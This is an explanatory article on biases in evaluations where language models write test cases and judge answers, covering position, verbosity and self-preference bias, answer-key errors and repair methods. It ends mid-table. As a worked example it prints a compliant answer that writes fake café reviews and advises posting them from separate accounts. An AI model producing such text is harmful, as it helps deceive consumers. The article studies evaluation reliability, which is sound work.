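# Bias when one language model writes the test cases and judges the answers

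## Tests that a language model writes and marks itself

Developers and outside evaluators need to measure how well and how safely a large language model answers written requests. For years they used questions written by people and graded the answers with answer keys or human graders. Many evaluations now use a language model for both tasks. The model that writes the test cases, and sometimes a reference answer for each, is the *generator*. The model that grades, classifies or compares the answers is the *judge*, and the model being tested is the *target*. When one model is both generator and judge, the evaluation is a *one-model pipeline*. Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves*, call this LLM-as-a-benchmark. In their translation tests, each of three models ranked itself first when it held both roles.

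### Why developers use models for both jobs

Human graders are expensive, and they have to be paid again for every new model. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, paid theirs, mostly graduate students, $20 for every 20 questions, or about $35 an hour. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026), guidance from government testing bodies, describes automatically graded tests as increasingly central to how organisations compare models and lists scale and consistency as their advantages. Consistency here means that the same grader marks every model, but that grader can still be wrong.

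Tests also become less useful over time. A benchmark (a fixed set of test questions with a scoring rule) is saturated when the best models' scores are too close to distinguish and near the highest that any model has reached. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) examined 60 text benchmarks and rated the saturation of 29 as high or very high. That count is uncertain because many benchmarks change band when the statistical error is estimated differently, though their order stays much the same. Keeping the questions private made no visible difference to saturation, but only four of the 60 benchmarks were private. Akhtar and colleagues recommend that designers refresh their questions periodically, which is easier when a language model writes them.

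Xu and colleagues point out that human-written tests may not be feasible for some languages and subjects. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, adds that a hand-built test can become obsolete once its questions leak into training data. It says that creating four new sets of tests took only a few days with Bloom, its test-generation tool. It is unclear whether machine-written tests stay useful for longer than human-written ones. The fully synthetic benchmarks in the saturation study show little saturation so far, but they are new, and benchmarks written by human experts have saturated comparatively little for their age.

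### One test item from start to finish

Suppose a developer wants to know how often a model will help with petty deception. The developer tells the generator to write 200 requests in which the owner of a small business asks for help misleading the public. One might read, "Write three reviews of my new café, as if by three different customers." *BenchBench* (Zheng, Luo and colleagues, 2026), a study of models as test designers, defines such an item as a question, a reference answer, and labels such as format and intended difficulty. For a test of behaviour, a rule for what counts as a pass can replace the reference answer.

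The target then receives the request and answers it. Here are two answers that two targets might give, both invented for illustration.

| Answer A: a refusal | Answer B: a compliant answer |
|---|---|
| I'm sorry, but I can't write reviews from customers who don't exist. I'd be glad to help you draft a message asking real customers to leave one. | Here are three reviews, each in a different voice. (1) Stopped in on a rainy Tuesday and stayed two hours. The flat white was the best I've had in months, and the owner remembered my name on the way out. (2) Great spot for families. My kids shared a slice of the lemon cake and have asked to go back every day since. Clean tables, friendly staff, fair prices. (3) I work remotely and I'm picky about cafés. Fast wifi, plenty of sockets, and nobody hurries you along. The soup of the day is worth ordering. Post them a few days apart and from separate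 accounts, so that they read as independent. I can also write a few four-star ones, which often look more believable. |

A *refusal* declines the request, with or without an explanation or an alternative, while a *compliant answer* does what the user asked. The compliant answer here is more than four times as long as the refusal, and such differences in length will matter later.

An ordinary program can check an answer when the right answer is a number or a letter, and *BenchBench* used such programs wherever possible. About 22% of its roughly 152,000 answers, or more than 30,000, still needed a verdict from a judge model. The café item has no answer key, so a judge has to read the text.

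A language model can judge answers in two ways. In *single-answer grading*, the judge sees one answer and gives it a score or a class. If it sees only answer A, it should return "refusal". In *pairwise judging*, it sees both answers and picks the better one or declares a tie. Which answer counts as better depends on the instructions. The standard pairwise prompt in the 2023 study by Zheng, Chiang and colleagues lists factors such as helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail, but doesn't mention harm. A judge that followed this prompt literally would probably choose the fake reviews. If told to pick the safer answer, the same judge should choose the refusal.

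In pairwise comparison, the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of targets, so ten targets make 45 pairs for every question and twenty make 190. Single-answer grading avoids this growth, but it can miss small differences between two answers, and its scores may shift when the developer changes the judge.

Finally the developer adds up the verdicts. With single-answer grading, the score of a target T over n test cases is

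score(T) = [J(x₁, T(x₁)) + … + J(xₙ, T(xₙ))] / n

where each x is a test case, T(x) is the target's answer to it, and J is the judge's verdict, here 1 for a refusal and 0 for compliance. A target with 168 refusals in 200 cases scores 84%. The generator affects this number through the choice of the x's, and the judge affects it through J. If the judge wrongly reads ten compliant answers as refusals, the score rises by five percentage points, and nothing in the final figure gives the error away.

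### Three judge biases and the 2023 study of them

Zheng and colleagues examined three possible faults of model judges in one study. The judges they tested (Claude-v1, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4) are several generations old, so the figures below are weak evidence of current models' error rates, but the definitions of the faults remain more useful. Most of the tests used MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-part questions in eight categories such as writing, maths and coding. People wrote the questions, so the study provides evidence about models as judges but not as test writers.

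*Position bias* is a change of verdict caused only by the order of the answers. To measure it, the researchers had GPT-3.5 answer each opening question twice, which gave pairs of very similar answers. Every judge compared each pair in both orders.

| Judge | Same verdict in both orders | Favoured whichever came first | Favoured whichever came second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude-v1 | 23.8% | 75.0% | 0.0% |
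| GPT-3.5 | 46.2% | 50.0% | 1.2% |
| GPT-4 | 65.0% | 30.0% | 5.0% |

Although the prompt asked the models to ignore the order of the answers, only GPT-4 was consistent in more than 60% of cases. The assistants' labels caused some of Claude-v1's inconsistency. When the researchers renamed the two assistants, its consistency rose to 56.2%, and it began to favour the second answer.

This test was hard because even people could not always tell the two answers apart. Order mattered much less when the answers differed in quality. GPT-4 gave the same verdict in both orders for 67.5% of comparisons between GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1, which performed similarly, and for 98.8% of comparisons between GPT-3.5 and the much weaker LLaMA-13B. Consistency was also higher on maths and coding questions (86%) than on humanities questions (36%).

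To counter this bias, the researchers asked the judge to compare each pair of answers twice, with the order swapped, and counted a win only if the same answer won both times. They also tried adding three examples of good judgments to the prompt. This raised GPT-4's consistency to 77.5%, but GPT-3.5 went from favouring the first answer to favouring the second, so higher consistency did not mean the bias was gone.

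*Verbosity bias* is a change of verdict caused by an answer's length rather than its content. To test for it, researchers took 23 answers that contained a numbered list, had GPT-4 rephrase the items without adding information, and inserted the rephrased items above the originals. A list of five items thus became a list of ten, with each point repeated. Claude-v1 and GPT-3.5 each preferred the padded version in 21 of the 23 cases (91.3%), while GPT-4 preferred it in two (8.7%). As a check, the researchers showed the judges pairs of identical answers, and the judges always called a tie.

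The padding test used a small sample of 23 answers, and answers are rarely longer purely because they repeat themselves. In the café example, answer B is longer because it completes the task, so a judge that preferred it might be responding to the content. The padding test doesn't show how judges treat such pairs.

*Self-preference* is a judge's tendency to rate its own answers higher than they merit. The 2023 paper calls it self-enhancement bias, a term from social psychology. The researchers collected answers from six models and compared each model's win rate under the machine judges with its rate under 58 human graders, who cast about 3,000 votes. GPT-4 gave itself a win rate 10% higher than the human graders did, and Claude-v1 gave itself one 25% higher. GPT-3.5 did not favour itself. But because GPT-4 and Claude-v1 also favoured some other models, the data were limited and the differences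 were small, Zheng and colleagues could not determine whether self-preference existed. A cleaner experiment would require rewriting an answer in another model's style while keeping its quality exactly the same, and they saw no easy way to do that.

The study also found a fault that matters when the model that writes the tests also writes the reference answers. On a handful of maths questions, GPT-4 accepted a wrong answer as correct in 14 of 20 trials, although it could solve at least some such problems when asked separately. Telling it to work out its own solution before grading cut the failures to six. Having it solve the problem in a separate step, then showing it that solution as a reference, cut them to three. A model's own answer can therefore help it grade, but if the same model does every step, mistakes in that answer would also affect the marking, though this study did not test that.

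Despite these faults in machine judges, the paper still made a strong case for using them. With ties excluded, GPT-4 agreed with human graders on 85% of first-turn comparisons, and the humans agreed with one another on 81%. With ties included, the figures were 66% and 63%. Excluding ties makes the judge look somewhat better, because the researchers counted a verdict as a tie if it changed with the order of the answers. They also wrote that their study "largely neglects safety". Applying its numbers to refusals is therefore an inference, and perhaps an unreliable one, since a refusal and a compliant answer differ in far more than quality.

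### Whether the model's own score is in the results

The effect of these biases depends on which models are being scored. If a model M writes the cases, judges the answers and is also one of the targets, its score can rise in two ways. M may overrate its own answers when judging, and it may write cases on which it does better than on cases from other authors. *Silencer* (2025) extended the idea of self-bias to this second role, and the resulting bias is called *generator self-bias* here. Neither effect requires intent, and the second can occur even if the judge has no self-preference.

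When M scores only other models, self-preference in the strict sense does not arise, because M has no score of its own to inflate. Position bias and verbosity bias remain, as does *family preference*, a judge's tendency to favour models from its own developer or lineage. *Play Favorites* (2025) reports evidence of family preference. If M is simply a lenient judge, it raises every model's score by about the same amount, and the ranking stays the same. This does not affect a choice between two models, but it can distort a decision about whether either refuses often enough to be released.

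The second situation is safer, at least when the target models are far apart in quality. Xu and colleagues found that leading models remained reliable testers of open-source models when the gap in quality was large. This fits GPT-4's near-perfect consistency in comparing GPT-3.5 with LLaMA-13B. Neither finding comes from safety tests. One chart can contain both situations. In the Bloom results that Anthropic published, Claude Opus 4.1 was the evaluator at every stage and also one of the models scored.

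## Why a model does better on questions it wrote

Researchers can measure generator self-bias on its own only if no model judges the answers. *Silencer* used multiple-choice questions, which need no judge, to measure how much better models do on tests they wrote, and then investigated why.

### Measuring the advantage

A model's raw scores on two tests can't settle the matter, since one test may simply be harder than the other. The researchers therefore compared each model M with a group of k reference models that took the same test:

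relative score of M = k × accuracy(M) / [accuracy(R₁) + … + accuracy(Rₖ)]

This is M's accuracy divided by the average accuracy of the group, so a value of 1 means that M did exactly as well as the average reference model. The self-bias of M is then

self-bias(M) = relative score on the test M wrote − relative score on a human-written test

where M supplied both the questions and the key of its own test.

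Suppose M gets 72% on its own test, where the reference models average 60%, and 77% on a human-written test, where those models average 70%. Its relative scores are 1.20 and 1.10, so its self-bias is 0.10, even though its raw score is lower on the test it wrote.

Seven models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemini 2.0 Flash, each wrote tests in mathematics and language understanding, then took every model's tests. The human-written baselines were MATH, a set of competition problems, and MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects. The average self-bias was 0.103 in mathematics and 0.058 in language understanding. On a test where the average model scores 60%, a self-bias of 0.103 amounts to about six percentage points.

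The human-written tests are an imperfect baseline, because a statistical check found signs that MATH questions had leaked into the training data of two of the seven models, and MMLU-Pro questions into that of four. A model that has seen the human test scores too high on it, which makes its measured self-bias too low and that of the other models too high. The averages are more reliable than the figures for single models. When the same seven models are also the whole reference group, as in this first measurement, their relative scores on any one test must average exactly 1, so the leaks cancel out in the average. The figure of 0.103 then means that models beat the group average by about 10% on their own mathematics tests.

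An earlier paper, *Efficacy of Synthetic Data as a Benchmark* (Maheshwari, Ivanov and El Haddad, 2024), used no human baseline. It took each model's lead over the group average on data the model wrote and subtracted its average lead on data that other models wrote. Across six models and six datasets, the results were small and mixed. On a scale from −1 to 1, Mixtral-8x7B scored +0.061, GPT-4o +0.033 and Llama-3-8B −0.038. The paper concludes that smaller models favour their own data and larger ones do not, but the evidence for this is thin. GPT-4o scored higher on this measure than the smaller GPT-4o-mini. The paper gives the larger Llama model an average of −0.095, but that figure is the sum of six values. With the correct average of about −0.016, the smaller Llama model no longer looks more biased than the larger one.

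### Familiar phrasing, favoured subjects and wrong keys

A model might do well on its own test because the wording is familiar, because it chose subjects it is good at, or because the answer key contains the model's own mistakes. *Silencer* tried to separate these causes by having the model supply one part of a test at a time.

To measure the effect of phrasing, the researchers had M reword the human-written questions and kept the human-written key. To measure the effect of subject matter, they kept M's questions but had another model reword them and write a new key. To measure the effect of wrong keys, they had M write the key to the human-written questions. In each case, they subtracted M's relative score on the original human-written test from its relative score on the altered test.

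| Source | What M supplied | Mathematics | Language understanding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar phrasing | The wording | 0.0205 | 0.0061 |
| Favoured subject matter | The choice of questions | 0.0247 | 0.0077 |
| Wrong keys | The answer key | 0.0921 | 0.0545 |
| Sum of the three | | 0.1373 | 0.0683 |
| Self-bias measured directly | All of these | 0.1032 | 0.0575 |

The three values add up to more than the total, so the sources overlap. A question that M gets right because it knows the subject can't also earn a point for familiar wording. The paper attributes 67% of the self-bias in mathematics to wrong keys, but this is a share of the sum, not of the directly measured bias. The exact shares therefore mean little, though wrong keys contribute much more than either of the other sources in both subjects.

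Another weakness of the subject-matter figure is that it depends on OpenAI's o3-mini, which reworded the questions and wrote the new keys because human annotation would have cost too much. Any mistakes it made affected the figure. Two of the seven models, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, are also from OpenAI, and if they tend to make the same mistakes as o3-mini, its keys would have favoured them. The wrong-key figure doesn't depend on o3-mini, but it comes from keys to human-written questions, and a model may make more or fewer mistakes on its own questions.

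### How a wrong key raises its author's score

Mistakes in an answer key help the model that wrote it, because that model will often make the same mistakes when it takes the test. If the mistakes were random, they would lower every good model's score by about the same amount.

In an invented example, models M and N each answer 85% of 2,000 questions correctly. M wrote the answer key, and 300 of its entries (15%) are wrong.

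| | M, which wrote the key | N, an equally good model |
|---|---|---|
| Matches on the 1,700 questions with a right key | 1,615 (95%) | 1,496 (88%) |
| Matches on the 300 questions with a wrong key | 210 (70%) | 60 (20%) |
| Total matches | 1,825 | 1,556 |
| Score | 91.3% | 77.8% |
| True accuracy | 85% | 85% |

M scores above its true accuracy, and N scores below its own. Since N is right on 1,700 questions, it must have given the right answer to 204 of the 300 questions with a wrong key, and it lost a point for each of them. A model that answered every question correctly would score 85% and rank below M.

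The wrong entries in the answer key account for a little over half of M's lead. M also does better on the questions where the key is right, for much the same reason. If it found the right answer when it wrote the key, it will probably find it again.

It is plausible that 15% of the keys are wrong. When o3-mini checked the keys in *Silencer*, it judged 87.7% of them right on average, with a range from 81.9% for Qwen-Plus to 92.7% for QwQ-32B. The 70% for M is an assumption, but there is better evidence for how often N repeats M's mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of hundreds of models on two public leaderboards. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on one leaderboard and 42% on the other, compared with 33% and 13% for random choice. In the example, N is wrong on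 96 of the 300 questions with a wrong key and repeats M's mistake on 60 of those 96, or 62.5%.

Models may share even more mistakes than that. Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models had more strongly correlated errors, even when they came from different developers. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. If N repeated M's mistake on 87% of those 96 questions, its score would rise only to 79.0%. N loses most of its points by answering correctly where the key is wrong, and sharing more of M's mistakes wouldn't recover those points.

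Kim and colleagues also used one model's answers at a time as the answer key and measured how this changed other models' scores. Each key inflated the scores of models weaker than the one that wrote it, especially those from the same developer, and lowered the scores of stronger models. A model-written key can therefore produce a bias much like family preference even when no judge reads the answers.

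*Silencer* includes a short proof that, on average, models match their own keys at least as often as one another's. Let pᵢ(y) be the probability that model i gives answer y to some question. If it writes the key and later answers the question independently, the probability of a match is the sum of pᵢ(y)² over all possible answers. Against model j's key, it is the sum of pᵢ(y) × pⱼ(y). With T models, the average match with one's own key, minus the average match over all pairs of test-taker and key-writer, comes to

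(1 / 2T²) × Σᵢ Σⱼ Σᵧ [pᵢ(y) − pⱼ(y)]²

A sum of squares can't be negative, and this one is zero only if all the models answer alike. The formula doesn't include the correct answer, so the advantage doesn't depend on any model being right.

This result holds only on average, and a single model can score lower on its own key than on another model's. For example, a model might pick option A 60% of the time and option B 40% of the time. It would match its own key with probability 0.6² + 0.4² = 52%. If another model always picks A, the first model would match that model's key with probability 60%.

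### Repairing a machine-written test

The repair that *Silencer* proposes needs several generators, and works in four steps:

1. **Pool the topics.** Each generator lists features that a question can have, such as its topic or the number of reasoning steps, with possible values for each. Every generator then receives all the lists, merges them, and writes questions to fit combinations drawn at random from the merged list.
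2. **Reword across models.** For each question, a generator chosen at random rewrites the text without changing its meaning.
3. **Check the keys.** All the generators answer each question. The author of the question reads their answers and reasoning, and then confirms or changes its key.
4. **Weight the tests.** The combined test takes more questions from generators whose results agree with those of the whole group. A program starts with equal weights, computes each model's weighted average score over all the tests, and measures how closely the scores on each generator's test correlate with those averages. The correlations become the new weights, with negative ones set almost to zero, and the program repeats the calculation until the weights stop changing.

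The weighting uses agreement with the group because developers who need machine-written tests often have no good human-written test for comparison. The researchers also tried weights based on each model's estimated self-bias and on its accuracy, but agreement tracked the true self-bias best.

The researchers added commonsense reasoning as a third kind of task, then tested the whole procedure on all three with two methods of writing questions. Average self-bias fell from 0.113 to 0.009. The correlation between models' scores on machine-written and human-written tests rose from 0.655 to 0.833. The procedure used about 30% more tokens (the pieces of text developers pay for).

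The step-by-step results are more surprising. These are the figures for mathematics with the main question-writing method:

| Version of the test | Self-bias | Correlation with the human-written test |
|---|---|---|
| No repair | 0.1205 | 0.786 |
| Pooled topics only | 0.1179 | 0.789 |
| Rewording only | 0.1074 | 0.795 |
| Checked keys only | 0.1109 | 0.830 |
| All three | 0.1002 | 0.837 |
| All three, tests combined with equal weights | 0.0218 | 0.922 |
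| All three, tests combined with adjusted weights | 0.0140 | 0.939 |

If wrong answer keys are the main source of self-bias, checking them should have removed much of it. The bias fell only from 0.1205 to 0.1109, probably because the check corrected few keys. By o3-mini's count, the share of correct keys rose from 87.7% to 89.2%, and for Gemini 2.0 Flash it fell slightly.

Combining the tests accounted for most of the drop in self-bias, and it seems to work by dilution. When seven generators contribute equally, one question in seven comes from M, so a self-bias of 0.10 should shrink to about 0.014. The measured values roughly follow this pattern, with 0.031 for three generators and 0.008 for seven. The questions are still biased, but each contributor gets only a small share of the advantage. A target that contributed no questions gets none, so it would be at a slight disadvantage, which should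 shrink as the number of contributors grows.

Checking answer keys against other models also has a limit, because models share mistakes. In the *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* tests, a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model had the right answer on 98.4%, but the vote often missed it. In *Silencer*, the model that wrote the question weighs the other models' reasoning instead of taking a vote on the key. But its weighting step rewards agreement, so if most of the generators share a mistake, a test that contains it could gain weight over one that doesn't.

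Developers can also create test cases without using a language model. *Scalable and Reliable Evaluation of AI Knowledge Retrieval Systems* (2026) describes a benchmark that fills document templates from a structured set of facts, so the right answers exist before the text does. This keeps any model's familiar phrasing, favoured subjects and wrong answer keys out of the test, but the method only suits tests of whether a system can find known facts in documents. According to the paper, a system that fails on these documents will also fail on real ones, but passing does not guarantee that it will succeed on real ones.

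### When the key is right, or there is no key

Apart from wrong answer keys, the remaining sources of bias are phrasing and subject matter. Both looked minor in *Silencer*, at 0.02 to 0.025 each in mathematics and less than 0.01 each in language understanding. Two studies from September 2026 give conflicting evidence on whether they are minor.

Hong, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *You Really Didn't Get That?*, tested whether models understand indirect and joking comments on Chinese social media. Eight models wrote multiple-choice questions about what a comment meant. Human reviewers discarded bad questions, repaired some others and confirmed the answers, and then the same eight models took the test. Some models wrote much easier questions than others, so the fairest comparison is between each model and the other seven on the questions it wrote. The averages in the right-hand column come from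 the paper's table of results.

| Author of the questions | Author's own accuracy | Average accuracy of the other seven |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 97.3% | 78.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 89.8% | 87.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 82.3% | 52.5% |
| Qwen 3.5 | 95.9% | 93.0% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 31.8% | 69.7% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 88.2% | 67.7% |
| Mistral Medium 3 | 80.8% | 53.2% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 81.5% | 44.7% |

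Seven of the eight models scored above the average of the other seven on the questions they wrote themselves, and the mean advantage over all eight was about 13 percentage points. Differences in general ability can't explain that mean, because every model counts once as the author and seven times among the others. Relative to the group average, the advantage is about 0.19, nearly twice the self-bias that *Silencer* found in mathematics.

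Some answer keys may be wrong, but probably too few to explain gaps of 30 points, since people who answered a random sample of 300 questions agreed with the key 90.8% of the time. Hong and colleagues suggest that models may benefit from their own phrasing, their style of answer options or the distinctions they tend to draw. Kimi K2.6 is an exception, with a score on its own questions far below every other model's. Writing questions and answering them are different tasks, and a model can evidently be good at only one of them.

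The other study varied only the wording. Park, Chen and Dettmers (2026), in *Synthetic Hospital*, built a medical benchmark in which the diagnoses and findings were fixed before a model, Kimi 2.5, wrote them up as patient records. To test whether Kimi benefited from reading its own prose, they had GPT 5.3 write up the same facts for 100 of the patients and gave both versions to four models. If familiar wording helped, GPT 5.3 should have scored higher on its own records than on Kimi's. It scored slightly lower on three tasks, and on the fourth, finding the relevant passages in a record, its score fell by 0.144, more than any other model's. Kimi's diagnosis score was 0.025 higher on GPT 5.3's version than on its own.

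This test is small and could easily miss an effect as slight as the one *Silencer* attributes to phrasing. Still, the two studies are fairly consistent. The writers in the social-media study chose what to ask and which wrong answers to offer, while the hospital study held the facts and labels fixed. The choice of question and options may therefore matter much more than prose style.

Rahmani, Ramineni and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding Bias in Synthetic Data for Evaluation*, also found bias in tests of search systems in which language models had written the queries, the relevance labels or both. In translation, where a test can consist of source texts alone, Xu and colleagues found that models gained an advantage just by writing those texts, partly because the texts each model wrote were too similar to one another.

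Most safety tests resemble the translation case, since a request for fake café reviews, for example, has no correct answer for the generator to get wrong. A generator might still choose forms of deception that it recognises easily, or word the requests in ways that it recognises easily, and so refuse more often on its own cases than on cases from other models or people. This is an inference, because none of these studies measured refusals. Kimi K2.6 was an exception, so the effect may not always favour the model that wrote the cases.

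If the generator writes the rule for what counts as a pass, that rule can be wrong, just as an answer key can. Suppose the rule counts a reply as a refusal only if it offers an alternative. A generator that usually offers one when it refuses will pass, while a model that refuses without offering one will fail on the same request. If the generator also vets its own cases, it may miss the error.

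## Why a judge favours its own answers

When the judge is also one of the targets, it grades some of its own answers. In 2023, Zheng and colleagues could not determine whether judges favour their own answers, and researchers have since proposed three reasons why they might. A judge may recognise its own writing, reward text it finds predictable, or react to a label that names the author. The first two ideas date from 2024, and later experiments only partly support each.

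### Recognising its own writing

Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, had GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 summarise 2,000 news articles that already had human-written summaries. Each model then saw pairs of summaries, one of them its own, and was asked in separate trials which summary was better and which one it had written. The researchers asked each question with the summaries in both orders and averaged the probability that the model gave to its own summary, producing one score for self-preference and another for self-recognition.

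GPT-4 identified its own summaries with 73.5% accuracy, while Llama 2 could not tell its summaries from those of the GPT models. All three models tested preferred their own summaries, most strongly when the alternative was written by a human.

The researchers then fine-tuned GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, meaning they trained them further on a narrow task. After training on summaries of 500 articles, both models recognised their own summaries more than 90% of the time. Across the different versions of the models, self-preference rose roughly linearly with self-recognition. Training on one set of news articles had much the same effect when the models were tested on the other set.

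Better summaries are unlikely to explain this correlation, because judges slightly preferred the summaries that the models had written before fine-tuning. The researchers also trained the models on unrelated tasks, such as picking the summary with more vowels, and these versions fell on the same trend line. They took this as evidence that fine-tuning had not distorted the result, but it could also mean that something other than self-recognition affects both scores. That factor may be confidence, because both scores are averages of the model's probabilities, and fine-tuning pushed those probabilities towards 0 or 1.

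Panickssery and colleagues write that their experiments support a causal link but don't fully validate it. They had no human ratings of the summaries, so some of the models' preference for their own summaries may have been deserved. But it can't all have been deserved, because the self-preference scores of any two models added up to more than 1. If the two models had agreed on which summary was better, their scores would have added up to exactly 1.

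Later work gives recognition a smaller role. Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, cites two studies that found no consistent self-recognition across ten models. His own analysis uses an experiment in which five models described products, research papers and films, and the same five then chose between each description and a human-written one. On average, a judge chose its own model's text only 1.9 percentage points more often than expected, after accounting for the text's general appeal and the judge's general preference for model-written text. That difference could easily be due to chance, and the data would almost certainly have revealed a difference of five points.

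All five judges did prefer machine-written text, choosing GPT-4's product descriptions over the human-written ones between 77% and 95% of the time. This may explain why the models in the 2024 study showed the most self-preference when their summaries were compared with human-written ones.

### Rewarding predictable text

A language model writes by giving a probability to each possible next token. Researchers can also run it over a finished text to see how probable it finds each token. Perplexity summarises the result:

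perplexity = exp(−[log p₁ + … + log p_N] / N)

where pᵢ is the probability that the model gives to token i, given the request and all the earlier tokens, and N is the number of tokens. If the model gives every token a probability of one in four, the perplexity is 4. A lower number means more predictable text. A model's own answers usually have low perplexity for that model, because it built them from tokens that it considered likely.

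Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, proposed that judges favour their own answers because they favour predictable text in general. Their data came from Chatbot Arena, a public site where people compare the answers of two models. They first measured how far each judge departed from the human votes:

bias = P(judge picks its own answer, when people preferred it) − P(judge picks the other answer, when people preferred that one)

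GPT-4 agreed with people 94.5% of the time when they preferred its answer and 42.5% of the time when they preferred the other answer. The difference between these rates gives a bias of 0.520, the highest of the eight judges. The 42.5% figure is based on only 278 pairs, because people preferred GPT-4's answer in about seven out of eight cases.

The researchers then grouped pairs of answers by their difference in perplexity and compared the judges' choices with human votes in each group. Four of the six judges favoured the more predictable answer more strongly than people did. At similar differences in perplexity, these four treated their own answers much like those of other models. Self-preference may therefore be a side effect of a preference for predictable text.

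The test left out GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 because their perplexities were not available, so it did not cover the judge with the largest bias. One of the four judges, oasst-pythia-12b, slightly undervalued its own answers by the first measure even though it favoured predictable text. The researchers also measured perplexity but did not vary it, so another feature of predictable answers might explain the judges' preference.

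In one example from Wataoka and colleagues, a user asked for a list of blue items. GPT-4 first explained that it could not see physical objects and then gave a list, while GPT-3.5 gave the list straight away. The human voter preferred the plain list, but GPT-4 preferred its own answer. Wataoka and colleagues suggest that advanced models may reward answers that follow their own policies, such as when to add a caveat. A judge in a safety test might therefore favour refusals worded as it would word them, but this is an inference from evidence about general chat.

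Later evidence suggests that predictability matters but leaves much unexplained. *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) compared answers in different languages and found a correlation of only about −0.3 to −0.4 between perplexity and a judge's preference, which accounts for 9% to 16% of the variation. Even when the difference in perplexity was the same, the judge tended to prefer English answers to Chinese ones. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) found that self-preference also depends on the style of the answers and on the data used in the judge's later training. According to Żatuchin, rewriting both answers in one style cut the effect in that study by a third to a half. Rewriting probably also changes how predictable an answer is, so style and predictability are hard to separate.

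### The authorship label

Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, removed writing style from the comparison by having models select story ingredients instead of writing prose. They gave ten models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, the same 200 one-sentence ingredients. Each model chose the 20 it considered most useful for a story, and did this 30 times. The choices were still distinctive enough for a simple classifier to identify the model behind a selection 50.7% of the time, compared with 10% by chance.

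The ten models then scored all 300 selections from 1 to 7 on four qualities, such as originality and coherence, with no information about who made them. Seven of the ten gave their own selections a higher average score. Kimi K2.6 had the largest gap, at 1.09 points, but nearly all the other judges also rated its selections highly.

After adjusting for the quality of the selections and the strictness of the judges, the researchers found an average self-preference of 0.18 points. This fell to 0.003 when they dropped two judges that gave most selections one of two neighbouring scores. When they kept all ten judges and let the effect differ between them, the 95% confidence interval for the average ran from −0.08 to 0.44 points, so a moderate effect is possible. But the result fits *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026), which reproduced four earlier studies and attributed an average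 of 89.6% of the measured self-preference to judges' uncertainty about which answer was better.

Chae and colleagues argue that their result also counts against the familiarity explanation, since a judge should find its own choices familiar. But all the models chose from the same sentences, and perplexity measures how predictable the wording is, so their experiment may not test the kind of familiarity that the 2024 study proposed.

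Their second experiment added labels. For each judge, the researchers found 40 pairs of selections, one by the judge and one by another model, that the judge had scored almost equally in the blind test. The judge then scored each selection on its own, sometimes with a note calling it "your own selection" and sometimes with a note attributing it to "another language model". These were the average scores:

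| Real author | Labelled as the judge's own | Labelled as another model's |
|---|---|---|
| The judge | 4.92 | 4.50 |
| Another model | 4.91 | 4.48 |

The label changed the score by 0.43 points on average, and the real author made almost no difference. All ten judges scored selections higher under the "own" label than under the "other" label. Compared with their blind scores, six judges raised selections labelled "own" and lowered those labelled "other". Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro reliably raised those labelled "own" but did not reliably lower the others, while GPT-5.5 reliably did only the lowering. Llama 4 Maverick lowered both, but lowered those labelled "other" more.

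The researchers repeated the experiment with 90 research proposals, after using a separate model to even out the writing style. The "own" label raised the overall score by about 0.2 points on a ten-point scale but lowered the feasibility score by about 0.1.

A pipeline can avoid this bias by not telling the judge who wrote each answer, which also rules out prompts that ask a model to review its "previous answer". If some label is unavoidable, putting the same one on every answer should largely preserve the ranking, though it could still shift the absolute scores that a release decision might depend on. None of these studies tested whether a label changes a judge's verdict on whether an answer refuses or complies.

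Hiding authorship does not remove a preference that comes from the answer itself. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026) had eight models rank their own and one another's medical answers, with the models' names hidden and then shown. On the 200 questions used to compare the two conditions, judges placed their own answers 1.24 places higher than the other judges did when names were hidden, and 1.15 places higher when names were shown. Showing names therefore slightly weakened the bias, whereas the "own" label in the story experiment created one. This might be because the medical judges saw model names but were not told which answer was their own, and because they compared eight answers side by side.

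### Yes-or-no criteria

If judges favour their own answers because quality is a vague idea, precise questions should reduce this bias. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) tested this in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* using rubrics, lists of yes-or-no criteria for an answer. The same twelve models, from five families, wrote and judged the answers.

For two of their three benchmarks, a program could check every criterion. IFEval has 541 prompts with instructions such as "no commas". LiveCodeBench contains programming problems, and here the judges had to decide whether a piece of code would pass each of 5,685 tests. The researchers counted false passes, in which a judge marked a criterion as met although the answer had failed it, and calculated

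self-preference ratio = false-pass rate on the judge's own answers / average false-pass rate on answers from unrelated models

A ratio of 1 means no self-preference, however lenient the judge is overall. The third benchmark, HealthBench, has 5,000 medical conversations with criteria written by people. Because no program can check these, the researchers used the majority vote of five judges as the reference. These are the ratios for seven of the twelve judges:

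| Judge | IFEval | LiveCodeBench | HealthBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.47 | 20.15 | 1.54 |
| GPT-oss-120B | 1.30 | 5.97 | 1.00 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.98 | 1.78 | 0.93 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.15 | 1.71 | 0.90 |
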